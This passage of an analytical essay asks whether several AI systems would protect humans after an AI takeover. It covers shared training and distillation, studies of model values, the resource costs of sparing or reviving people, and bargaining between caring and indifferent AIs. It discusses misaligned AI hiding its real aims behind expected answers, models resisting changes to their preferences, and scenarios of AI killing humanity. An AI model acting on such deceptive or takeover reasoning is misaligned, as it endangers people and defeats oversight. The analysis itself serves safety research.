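Models from different companies may also be related through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), lists six Chinese companies that drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and describes distillation as the core of their development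 strategy. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent US developers now also build products on Chinese open models.

A distilled model can pick up its teacher's preferences along with its skills. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested pairs of teacher models that leaned toward the opinions of different demographic groups. The student models trained only on their teachers' answers to ordinary tasks, which contained no opinions about those groups, but still came to agree more with the group their teacher favored. The effect was strongest when the teachers had learned from opinions about religion.

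*Imprinting* (2026) bears more directly on which systems would protect people, because its teachers differed in how willing they were to accept harm. The students generally moved in their teacher's direction on a benchmark of that willingness, but two other safety benchmarks showed no consistent effect. A student may therefore inherit an attitude to harm that shows up only in some situations.

In one example of subliminal learning, a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to talk about cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits as well. It is unclear how widely subliminal learning happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights.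 If that is right, subliminal learning may matter little in the full training of a large model.

Two AI systems can therefore be more or less distinct. Learning that one doesn't care about people should end our hopes for the other if they are copies, and lower them a good deal if one was distilled from the other. It should lower them less if two companies trained the systems with different data, different methods and no common teacher model, but few leading companies are likely to be that independent of each other.

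### Evidence that models are alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring simulation that closely matches the arithmetic for AI protectors. Firms used language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If twenty firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from a set of twenty, about 20 percent got none, roughly the share expected with only five or six independent firms.

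Shared mistakes don't explain all of that gap. Some firms will have picked the same model, and good judges should agree about applicants who really are unsuitable. But different models also tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If mistakes about values follow the same pattern, more capable AIs will make more similar ones.

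There is some evidence that AI systems' values do not differ independently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. From these choices they worked out how highly each model rated each outcome. The more capable two models were, the more similar their ratings were, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training data is the cause.

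The values the models were converging on are only partly reassuring. More capable models mostly gave lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. But the choices of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American and would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which OpenAI probably didn't intend. If odd valuations like these came from shared data, many other models could have them too.

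*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect agreement among ten AI models in the values they chose when giving advice. The researchers took 3,000 real requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses that each expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence or power. Five American and five Chinese models chose among the responses, and the researchers compared how often each model chose each value. Every pair of models had a correlation between 0.99 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among 47 people who took a shorter version, the correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

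This probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Each person answered only about 110 questions while the models answered thousands, so chance affected the people's profiles much more. The profiles are also averages, and two models with the same average can disagree about many individual cases. The average person's profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model's, so the measure barely distinguishes models from humanity as a whole. The comparison does suggest that no leading company, American or Chinese, has trained a model with an extremely unusual ranking of ordinary human values.

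Studies of wording provide weaker evidence. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 percent similar, by a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look alike. By their count, 20 to 32 percent of answers that express different ideas also pass the 80 percent mark that Jiang and colleagues use as a sign of convergence. Some resemblance remains after this correction, but a model's choice of metaphor is almost no evidence of whether it would spare people.

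### Evidence that models differ

The companies' training does affect which values their models favor. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that each set one worthwhile value against another. In one, an employee wants a paragraph that promises the board a 50 percent saving, with no caveats. In another, someone wants a story that makes shoplifting look exciting, with no moral. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and an AI judge scored how strongly each answer favored either value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and there was wide disagreement across most of the models on more than 70,000. Anthropic's Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while Google's Gemini models tended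 to prioritize emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok tended to prioritize efficiency.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for hard cases, so their count doesn't measure how often models disagree in normal use. It is also compatible with the near-perfect correlations that Huang and colleagues found, since people with the same general principles often disagree about particular cases. The decision that matters for human survival would be a particular, extreme case, and an average over thousands of everyday dilemmas could easily hide a disagreement about it. But the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found are about how to serve a user, which is weak evidence that models would disagree about whether people should live.

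Some apparent differences in values are differences in how models respond to a request. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 requests that involved conflicting values. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully with all of them and Claude Opus 4.7 with 35 percent, but almost all of the gap came from Claude asking a clarifying question first. The two Chinese models in the test, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, complied about as often as OpenAI's GPT-5.

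Affonso's games provide better evidence of a real difference. The 25 models were about equally good at strategy and coordination, but they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at rates from 1.5 percent to 71.5 percent, compared with about 37 percent for people. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than the model's size or reasoning ability. The last of the ten rounds is especially informative because nobody can punish a betrayal in it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro never did, after cooperating more than half the time through round nine.

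After an AI takeover, humans would be like the other player in round ten, with no way to punish anyone, so a system that is considerate only while it has something to gain would not help them. If future systems differed as much as these models did, the chance that at least one kept cooperating would rise quickly with the number of companies. But the models were playing a text game for points against computer programs, and Affonso concedes that those that cooperated to the end may not have thought the game through. Cooperation also moved sharply in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google within a few generations, so nobody can tell from today's models which company's future systems would be considerate.

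*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred models' priorities from their clinical decisions and compared them with those of a panel of physicians. It found no significant difference in how much priorities varied within each group, though this doesn't prove that the models vary as much as the physicians. Patients do well among doctors with different priorities because nearly all doctors want their patients to live. AI systems that varied as doctors do would also be safe because nearly all of them wanted people to live, and their variety would contribute little to that safety.

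Chinese models don't form a separate group in their values, even though their different language, laws and customers might be expected to make them independent. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen closely followed values that surveys have found in China, while DeepSeek's model was closer to American models in its attitude to hierarchy. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) finds that the Chinese models partly overlap with the others, but treats the result as exploratory because the groups were small. According to *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), alignment training pulls all models' moral judgments in Mandarin toward a Western baseline. DeepSeek's model departed modestly from that baseline, mainly on subjects such as corruption,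 where political moderation is the likely reason.

Chinese companies' models also differ from one another. *Not a Monolith* (2026) compared how models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu cooperate and reported differences between the companies. As with American models, the company that built a model seems to matter more than the country it comes from.

### From today's models to more capable ones

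All these tests used models that their developers had trained to be helpful and harmless. Humans would need protection from systems in which that training failed. A misaligned AI could learn what its developers wanted to hear and answer every question about values accordingly. If several systems did this, tests like these would show near-perfect agreement between them even if their real aims had nothing in common.

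A model's stated values are a poor guide to its choices, even without deceit. Huang and colleagues also gave their ten models a standard values questionnaire, and the answers correlated at only 0.32 with the models' choices in the advice scenarios. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. Neither the questionnaire nor the scenarios tested what a model would do with real power.

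The tests provide more evidence about how training makes AI systems alike or different than about what the systems aim for. They show that companies using overlapping data and similar methods get models that share mistakes and many preferences but differ in some dispositions that each company's own training affects. This counts against treating ten companies' systems as ten independent chances that some will protect humans, and also against treating them as one chance. The tests don't establish whether concern for humans is one of the shared traits or one that varies. It may be similar across models if it comes mainly from human writing, since they are trained on much of the same text, but if it comes mainly from later training, it may vary between companies as much as cooperation does.

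Reflection could also make AI systems' values more alike, since an AI that can think about its own values might change them. Habryka expected a mind that thinks hard about caring for others to find no reason to favor those who already exist. If that is true of minds in general, every system that started out caring would reach the same conclusion, and having more of them would only delay humans' loss of protection. If reflection instead helps each system work out what it already wanted, small initial differences in values could become large.

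Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had reversed. Systems like these might try to protect their values from change, which would preserve whatever variety existed when they became powerful enough to do so. The more capable models in that study had more similar preferences, but developers had trained each model separately, so the study doesn't show what happens to an AI's values when it reflects.

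Further training could make AI systems' values more alike or more different. Companies compete to make models better at much the same work, such as writing software, so if concern for humans got in the way of that work, training would weaken it in all of them. Yet the same kind of competition moved OpenAI's and Google's models in opposite directions in Affonso's games. *The One-Word Census* (2026) also notes that AI-written text is a growing part of the web. Each new model therefore learns partly from its competitors' output, even without deliberate distillation.

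Systems that talk to each other may also become more alike. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) showed models other participants' answers and tested whether they changed their own. All the models conformed readily when the others' answer was close to their own, but hardly at all when it was far away. Ten other participants had little more effect than five, and often less. A group could therefore lead a model far from its first answer in small steps. The answers in the study were choices of words, though, and an AI's aims might be much harder to change. If aims can shift in the same way, a single system that cares about humans could gradually lose that concern among many indifferent ones, although its concern could also spread to the others.

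### Making systems differ on purpose

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) propose cultivating variety among AI systems instead of relying on alignment. They argue that complete alignment is mathematically impossible, because no general procedure can predict everything a sufficiently powerful computer program will do. They therefore want many AIs with different and partly conflicting goals, so that no single system dominates and humans can side with whichever is friendliest. They write that the probability of all the systems becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of systems grows.

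The impossibility argument from Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues doesn't show that developers can't align the systems they build. No procedure can predict the behavior of every program, but mathematicians can still prove that a particular program behaves in a particular way. The exponential fall in the probability that every system is harmful again comes from the formula for independent chances. They assume independence by supposing that the agents have unrelated objectives, but agents with unrelated objectives could still all be indifferent to people. And if a single hostile system could kill everyone, the relevant probability is that at least one system is hostile.

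Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Grok models debate how to stop the exploitation of nature, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation." A person joined some debates to provoke the models and change their minds, and two small open models played that role in others. The open models had more varied opinions, while the safeguards on commercial models seemed to narrow what they would say. The experiments show that different models can take different positions in an argument, but they don't test whether the models' aims would fail independently if the models had power.

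Changing a model's instructions, or the character it plays, does not fix a fault in its training. To guard against such a fault, the training methods themselves would have to vary. In the earlier illustration, a training method has a 10 percent chance of being able to produce caring systems, and if it can, each system built with it has an even chance of caring. Ten systems built with one method have about a 10 percent chance of including one that cares. If developers instead built five with that method and five with another that had the same chance, independent of the first, the figure would be 18 percent. With ten independent methods and one system from each, it would be back to 40 percent.

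On these assumptions, even a poor alternative would be worth trying. If the second method had only a 2 percent chance of being able to work, splitting the ten systems between the two methods would still give about an 11 percent chance that at least one system protects humans. When all ten use the first method, the last five add only 0.3 percentage points, so developers would lose almost nothing by building those five another way. Dung and Mai similarly think safety research should often favor techniques that fail for different reasons from the rest, even if those techniques fail more often.

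Scientist AI is the least like the others of the techniques discussed. It is a proposal for a system that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. It might avoid many of the faults that ordinary training methods share. But a system with no goals would not try to protect anyone, so it could help only if people or other AIs could still use it.

Developers have little reason to make their systems' values differ independently. A method that works well for one company soon spreads to its competitors, and an unfamiliar one is likely to be slower and more expensive. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) observes that people working on AI safety value uniformity and treat any departure from safe behavior as a failure. This is sensible for each model considered alone, because deliberately giving a system unusual aims would make it more dangerous.

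Developers could take a smaller risk by varying the kind of protection they aim for. One developer might try to train an AI to care about people's welfare, and another to leave people and their surroundings alone, as Nesov suggested. A mistaken idea of welfare would then spoil only the first attempt. Both would still fail if current training can't reliably give an AI any chosen aim.

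## What it costs to keep humans alive or revive them

The fewer resources it takes to keep humans alive, the less an AI has to care about them to protect them. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks three forms of protection by the resources they need. Leaving Earth habitable would take the most, though he thinks probably less than a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually control. Wrecking the planet and keeping people in shelters would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as uploads would take the least, perhaps about a trillionth, or less if the details of industrial growth allow it. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

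### Why delay is the main cost

The resources people consume are a minor part of what it would take to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The sun gives off nearly 500 trillion times that much. Housing them need not take much material either. For example, a space station built with 125 cubic meters of material per person would use about a billionth of Earth's volume.

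The larger loss to the AI is time. An AI that takes over starts out on Earth, among people, and can grow faster if it ignores them. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their book's online supplement, that such an AI could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes to other stars. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He added that people who expect AI to advance as abruptly as Yudkowsky and Soares do should expect a delay of hours or days.

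The later an AI's probes leave Earth, the fewer galaxies they can ever reach, because the accelerating expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of range. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance light can travel between now and the end of the universe. Nothing that leaves Earth today can reach a galaxy beyond that horizon, and most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, estimates that about four billion galaxies are still within reach and that one is lost for every few years of delay. If the rate is one every three years, an AI loses about seven trillionths of those galaxies by waiting a month and about 80 trillionths by waiting a year. Both figures fall within Christiano's range for what an AI would gain by killing everyone, a billionth to a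 trillionth of its resources.

An economy that grows fast also recovers quickly from early sacrifices. AI 2027, a fictional scenario about a race to build superintelligence, describes a robot economy that could double about once a year. If such an economy gave up a tenth of its resources, it would recover the loss in about eight weeks. An AI with no concern for people would still prefer to avoid that delay. In the scenario's darker ending, the ruling AI builds around humans for about three months, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans are too much in the way.

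### When protection costs more

A month's delay matters little only if the AI is patient. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over, because much of the value might be gone by the time it finished, and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

The figure of a billionth also holds only if the AI can reach distant resources. If it could never leave the solar system, it would lose far more by sparing Earth, which has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. The AI might also want Earth in particular. Christiano mentions an AI that cares about turning this planet into a giant datacenter, and no number of distant stars would make up for leaving Earth alone. A race between AI systems would also increase the loss from sparing Earth.

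A commenter on *The Sun is big* distinguished caring a little from caring enough, and imagined an AI that would pay one dollar for a person's survival. While its factories are taking Earth apart, the AI has to manufacture the food, oxygen and safe environment that Earth used to provide, and a dollar does not buy a place in a space habitat. This problem is worst early on, because a habitat that takes a noticeable part of an AI's industry in the first year would take a trivial part a few decades later.

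### The dispute about sunlight

Sparing Earth would not keep humans alive if the AI took the sun's light. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how it might build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun, or pull matter out of the sun and fuse it more efficiently. Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach Earth would take some work. Collectors nearer the sun orbit faster than Earth does, so the gap would not stay lined up with Earth on its own, and the collectors' heat would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the AI could probably solve these problems.

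Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 ten-billionths is Earth's share of the sun's light. Greenblatt's billionth, though similar in size, is a share of everything AIs will ever control, which could include billions of galaxies. Going without Earth's share of the sunlight would matter most to an AI while the sun was its only star. Even then, an economy that doubled once a year would grow by 4.5 ten-billionths in about a fiftieth of a second.

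Yudkowsky accepts that keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources. He disputes the claim, common among people who want AI to advance faster, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He later explained that Bernard Arnault could easily spend the $77, but that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. He and Soares likewise write that an AI will supply the 800 gigawatts only if it prefers the result to everything else it could achieve with that power. Similarly, most people don't give the nearest anthill the little sugar it would take to keep the ants well fed.

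An AI could be willing to keep humans alive or revive them without caring about them very much. It only has to prefer them to the least important thing it does with its power. For an AI with a whole star's power, that could be very unimportant, unless extra power never lost its value.

Some readers objected to the choice of Arnault, who by one commenter's estimate has given about $100 million to charity. It would have been correct to guess that someone so rich would give something to the less fortunate. Another reader pointed out that humans are asking to keep something they already have, which people grant more readily than a gift. A third said that an earlier version of the essay answered the first objection by using Bill Gates, who gives money away for his own purposes and not to whoever asks. The critics are right that someone who already has some concern for others makes small sacrifices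 easily, but that doesn't mean an AI will have that concern.

Humans also could not count on buying the sunlight with their work. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the time needed to make a supply of hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25 in one country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But these gains are relative to the countries leaving each other alone. The law doesn't show that people would produce more value with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence would if it took it for itself.

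Having more AI systems could make Earth less likely to keep its sunlight. Some might be content with a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky doubts that all of them would be, since companies will keep building AIs that solve harder problems and earn more money. Even an AI that preferred to minimize its effort might find that building a more ambitious successor was the easiest option. One ambitious system would be enough to enclose the sun, and Earth would then freeze unless a system that cared about humans bought or defended Earth's share of the light.

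### Whether it would pay to get rid of humans

Soares recalled, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square meter of sunlight provides in a day. He thought the extra energy might let an AI reach a few more galaxies. If his figure holds for the whole planet, burning everything alive would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in ten days. A complete swarm of solar collectors around the sun would gather that much in less than a thousandth of a second. Christiano called the gain a rounding error next to the loss from delay. An indifferent AI would still take the energy, but an AI with even a faint wish to keep people alive would have little reason to.

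Soares also worried that an AI would find it easier to kill humans than to stop them building a rival. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, replied that guarding humans would also take few resources. He argued that several superintelligent police for every person, who could also run the human habitat, would use little compared with feeding the people, and even less compared with a trillionth of all resources. They would be more copies of the security the AI society already had everywhere else. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could use far less than a trillionth of its resources and have far less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

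Both replies describe an AI that has already won. Christiano accepts that a weaker AI still fighting for control might find killing most people the easiest way to win. Guarding people, like feeding and housing them, is most burdensome at the start, so an AI that cared only slightly about them might want to delay all of it.

### Bringing people back

Nesov suggests that an AI might use the fewest resources to preserve humanity by digitizing everyone, expanding industry on Earth at once, and rebuilding people's bodies or running them as uploads when it is more convenient. An AI could use even less by skipping the scans and restarting humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be humans in the first society. This might save the species, but Nesov acknowledges that it would kill everyone now living.

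Reviving particular people requires enough information about them to survive, so someone must have a reason to keep it until a caring system can use it. In the darker ending of AI 2027, robots scan the victims' brains for "future study or revival," but no caring system comes along. Five years later the scans are still in a memory bank, while bioengineered creatures that distantly resemble humans sit in offices and approve of everything the AI does.

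As that story suggests, an AI could keep such records without caring about people. It might want to study its own origins or hope to sell the records to aliens. The essay *epistle to the successor*, addressed to a future AI, argues for keeping options open, since an AI that expects to know much more later may then discover a reason to want humans around. The essay adds that killing people and resurrecting them could take more resources than preserving them. Storage would take few resources. Eight billion preserved brains would weigh about 11 million tons and, packed together, would fit in a cube roughly 220 meters on a side. Collecting them would be harder, because brains decay soon after death and the AI might have to collect them during a takeover.

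An AI system that keeps people alive has to act before they die and can never stop, but one that revives them can wait centuries. By then the rush to expand is over, and even a tiny share of power brings far more resources than the whole Earth once provided. For example, a system with a billionth of four billion galaxies would have four galaxies.

The system that cares about people also may not be the one that kept the records. Suppose each of five value systems has a 20 percent chance of keeping records and a 10 percent chance of caring about people, all independently. The chance that at least one does both is just under 10 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single system. If a caring system could always obtain another's records, the chance of revival with five systems would be about 28 percent.

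### What a record would have to contain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal processes that make a brain behave as it does, from a simulation, which only matches the behavior. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. A diary contains far too little information to single out its writer's brain.

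To emulate a brain, researchers want a map of the connections between its neurons, molecular details that affect connection strength and how easily each neuron fires, and recordings of the living brain's activity. They can make the map from a dead brain by preserving it chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometers thick, imaging the slices with an electron microscope, and tracing each neuron with software. Several complete maps of adult fruit fly brains now exist. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost nearly $9 trillion. The data for even a small mammal's brain can run to exabytes, or billions of gigabytes.

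A superintelligence could presumably do this far more cheaply, but it might still lack information. Electron microscopes capture few of the molecular details, and a dead brain has no activity left to record. Even in living animals, no method has captured every signal from more than 90 percent of a brain's neurons at once. Reviving someone from a preserved brain would therefore require inferring how it functioned from its structure, which nobody yet knows how to do. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody knows which details an emulation needs, and that these might include particular proteins, signaling chemicals, or brain cells other than neurons. An AI that stored only the wiring could lose something essential. A well-preserved brain would be safer than a scan, because a later system could examine it again with better instruments.

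Some people already arrange to have their brains frozen after death. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one reader doubted that this could work because nobody can revive even a frozen mouse. Another replied that a superintelligence would infer the mind from the positions of the brain's molecules rather than thaw it. Even a synapse contains a great many atoms, the commenter added, so the damage from freezing might leave enough traces to do this. On this view, a person is beyond recovery only when the information is gone, which is called information-theoretic death. The storage vessels need no electricity, but they lose about 1 percent of their liquid nitrogen a day, so someone would have to keep refilling them during and after a takeover.

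Resources cannot replace lost information about a person. An AI that cared about humans and controlled four galaxies could build a person who fitted all the surviving evidence, but many other possible people would fit it equally well. If 300 independent yes-or-no facts about a brain are missing, there are more candidates than atoms in the observable universe, and no way to tell which one was real. An AI that starts protecting humans after they have died can therefore revive only those whose records somebody kept.

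### Whether the revived person is the same person

Some people would not regard any of this as survival. The reader who doubted that freezing could work cared only about the continuation of their own first-person experience, and thought a copy with similar memories would be more like a twin who had split off unusually late. Uploading raises the same doubt, because if a scan left the original person unharmed, there would be two people with the same memories, and the original would probably be no less afraid of dying. People who think a person consists of memories and character can reply that both are continuations of the person scanned.

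Soares counts the destruction of everyone's bodies as death, though he grants that an AI might store people's brain-states and that aliens might restore them. He notes that most people say they believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, he and Yudkowsky compare unlikely forms of survival to the chance that a brilliant doctor saves someone who has drunk poison but leaves them paralyzed from the neck down. They say nobody would mention that chance to a friend who was about to drink the poison.

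Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person would, on reflection, object to it or to what happens to them afterward. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he also said he would not call it killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and later revived them. An AI could apply the test of reflection without asking people, but it would have to predict their answers correctly. If it respected those answers, it would have to keep the bodies of those who rejected uploading alive, which would take more resources than uploading them.

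## How a caring minority could bargain with an indifferent majority

A system that cares about humans may be too weak to protect them by force. If it holds a millionth of all resources and indifferent systems hold the rest, it can't stop them from taking Earth apart. But it may be able to offer them some of its resources in exchange for leaving Earth alone, because human survival could matter a great deal to it and they would give up very little by sparing Earth.

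Economists call the benefits to both sides of such an exchange the gains from trade. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives an example in which Bill and Jack barter without money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill but only 1 to Jack, and Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. In Nash's solution, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Although nobody has made anything new, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale.

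The two sides can bargain without approving of each other's aims. Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) describes deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first powerful AI. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, while the welfarists would remove most wild habitat to end that suffering. Each side has an even chance of winning and imposing its values everywhere. If victory is worth 100 and defeat nothing, racing on is worth 50 to each. They could agree instead to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists would miss least. That deal might guarantee each side 60.

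Neither side would accept less than it expects to get by fighting, so a side with a 20 percent chance of winning can insist on at least 20 percent of what is at stake. Tomasik acknowledges that this rewards power, regardless of what people think is fair. But he also expects that satisfying a wish for human survival would take few resources.

### The price of sparing Earth

Both sides would usually prefer many possible bargains to no deal. Nash proposed a rule for choosing among them. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and selects the bargain that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over that point. He proved that no other rule meets a few reasonable conditions. These require that the parties never settle for a bargain if another would be better for both, that parties in identical positions gain equally, and that ruling out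 some of the bargains they would have rejected doesn't change their choice.

Suppose the indifferent majority would lose a billionth of all resources by sparing Earth. A caring system holds a millionth, and would give up all of that, but no more, to keep humans alive. If four billion galaxies are within reach, the caring system can expect to own 4,000 of them, and the majority would lose four by sparing Earth. If the talks fail, the majority uses Earth, people die and the caring system keeps its 4,000 galaxies. Both sides would be better off than that if the caring system gave the majority more than four but fewer than 4,000 galaxies in exchange for sparing Earth.

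The majority gains the number of galaxies it receives minus the four it gives up to protect humans, and the caring system gains 4,000 minus the number it hands over. The product of the two gains is largest when they are equal, which happens when the caring system hands over 2,002 galaxies. That is about half its wealth and some 500 times what the majority gives up. Nash found that both parties likewise make the same profit whenever they can pay in something they value in the same way, such as money.

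The more the caring system values human survival, the more it would give up in a Nash bargain. If it valued survival at twice its wealth, it would give up everything it owned. People would survive under any deal in the bargaining range, but they might fare worse if the caring system gave up more, since it might have used some of those galaxies for their benefit.

*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Eric Rasmusen, 2020) points out that the economist Ariel Rubinstein derived the same even split from a game in which players take turns making offers, rather than from Nash's conditions. In Rasmusen's own model, each player decides how tough to be, and toughness always brings some risk that the talks will collapse. The more risk-averse player ends up with less. That player would probably be the caring system, because failed talks could kill people it couldn't revive.

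### Hidden concern and competing sellers

Nash assumed that each party knows exactly what the other wants, but a caring system could do much better by hiding how much it cares. If it convinced the majority that it would give up at most eight galaxies for human survival, the amount it gives up under Nash's solution would fall to six, and it would keep 3,994.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, proved that a party that knows everyone's preferences can use lies like this to get any bargain that both sides prefer to the disagreement point. It does this by claiming that all the other acceptable bargains are useless to it. But the majority could lie as well. If it claimed to need at least 3,000 galaxies in return for sparing Earth, while the caring system claimed it could give at most eight, no deal would fit both claims, and people would die even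 though a deal was possible. Armstrong found that when both sides lie, they usually end up at the disagreement point.

If the systems could inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, neither could lie about its preferences. The caring system would then have to concede the full amount in exchange for human safety, but people would be safer because the negotiation would be less likely to fail.

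Competition among the indifferent systems would reduce how much the caring minority had to offer them, without any deceit. Suppose ten indifferent systems could each guarantee human survival alone by giving up four galaxies. If one of them asked for 2,002 galaxies in return, another could profitably offer to do it for 1,900, and they would keep undercutting each other until the lowest offer was close to four. If one system had to give up four galaxies and the next lowest had to give up twelve, the first would end up receiving just under twelve.

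A caring minority can bargain with indifferent systems only if a single one of them can deliver what it sells. This would work for brain scans, since several systems might have copies and any one of them could hand a copy over. It would work less well for a living Earth, because one system's promise to leave the planet alone does little to protect it if nine others are free to destroy it.

### Merging into one agent

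The systems might prefer to merge into one agent instead of bargaining over each issue separately. In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong suggests that two agents who expect to keep meeting should put their preferences on a common scale, add them together, and both work to maximize the total. A group of AI systems could do something similar by building a successor that weights each member's preferences, most obviously by that member's share of power.

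Merging could be much worse for humans than a contract. Let the strength of a system's caring be the fraction of all resources that it would value as highly as human survival. The merged agent will spare humans only if the caring system's share of power, multiplied by the strength of its caring, is greater than the fraction of resources needed to protect them. Suppose protection takes a billionth of all resources and the caring system has a millionth of the power. If the strength of its caring is a hundredth, the product is a hundred-millionth, which is ten times the fraction needed, so humans survive. If the strength is a ten-thousandth, the product is only a tenth of the fraction needed, and the merged agent uses Earth for something else.

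Yet if a system holds a millionth of all resources and values human survival as much as a ten-thousandth of them, it values human survival a hundred times as much as everything it holds. It would have given up all its resources to save people. The table compares the two arrangements for a system with this share of resources, when protecting humans takes a billionth of the total.

| Strength of caring | If the systems bargain separately | If they merge, with weights equal to power shares |
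|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of everything | Humans live, and the caring system pays all it has | Humans live |
| A ten-thousandth | Humans live, and the caring system pays all it has | Humans die |
| A millionth | Humans live, and the caring system pays about half of what it has | Humans die |
| A ten-billionth | Humans die, because no price suits both sides | Humans die |

A separate system can spend its own resources on whatever matters most to it. In a merged agent, the majority's preferences count in every decision, with almost a million times the weight of the minority's. If every member values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, the merged agent does best by putting everything into one member's project. In the discussion of *Gains from trade*, Wei Dai gave the example of Alice and Carol, who both value resources this way. If Alice starts with slightly more, Armstrong's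 method gives her everything.

The caring minority would therefore refuse a merger on these terms. It would give up a millionth of everything and might get nothing in return, not even human survival, so it would do better with no deal. As one participant in the same discussion observed, to merge in a way that reliably leaves nobody worse off, the parties have to start from an outcome they all accept and work backward to the weights.

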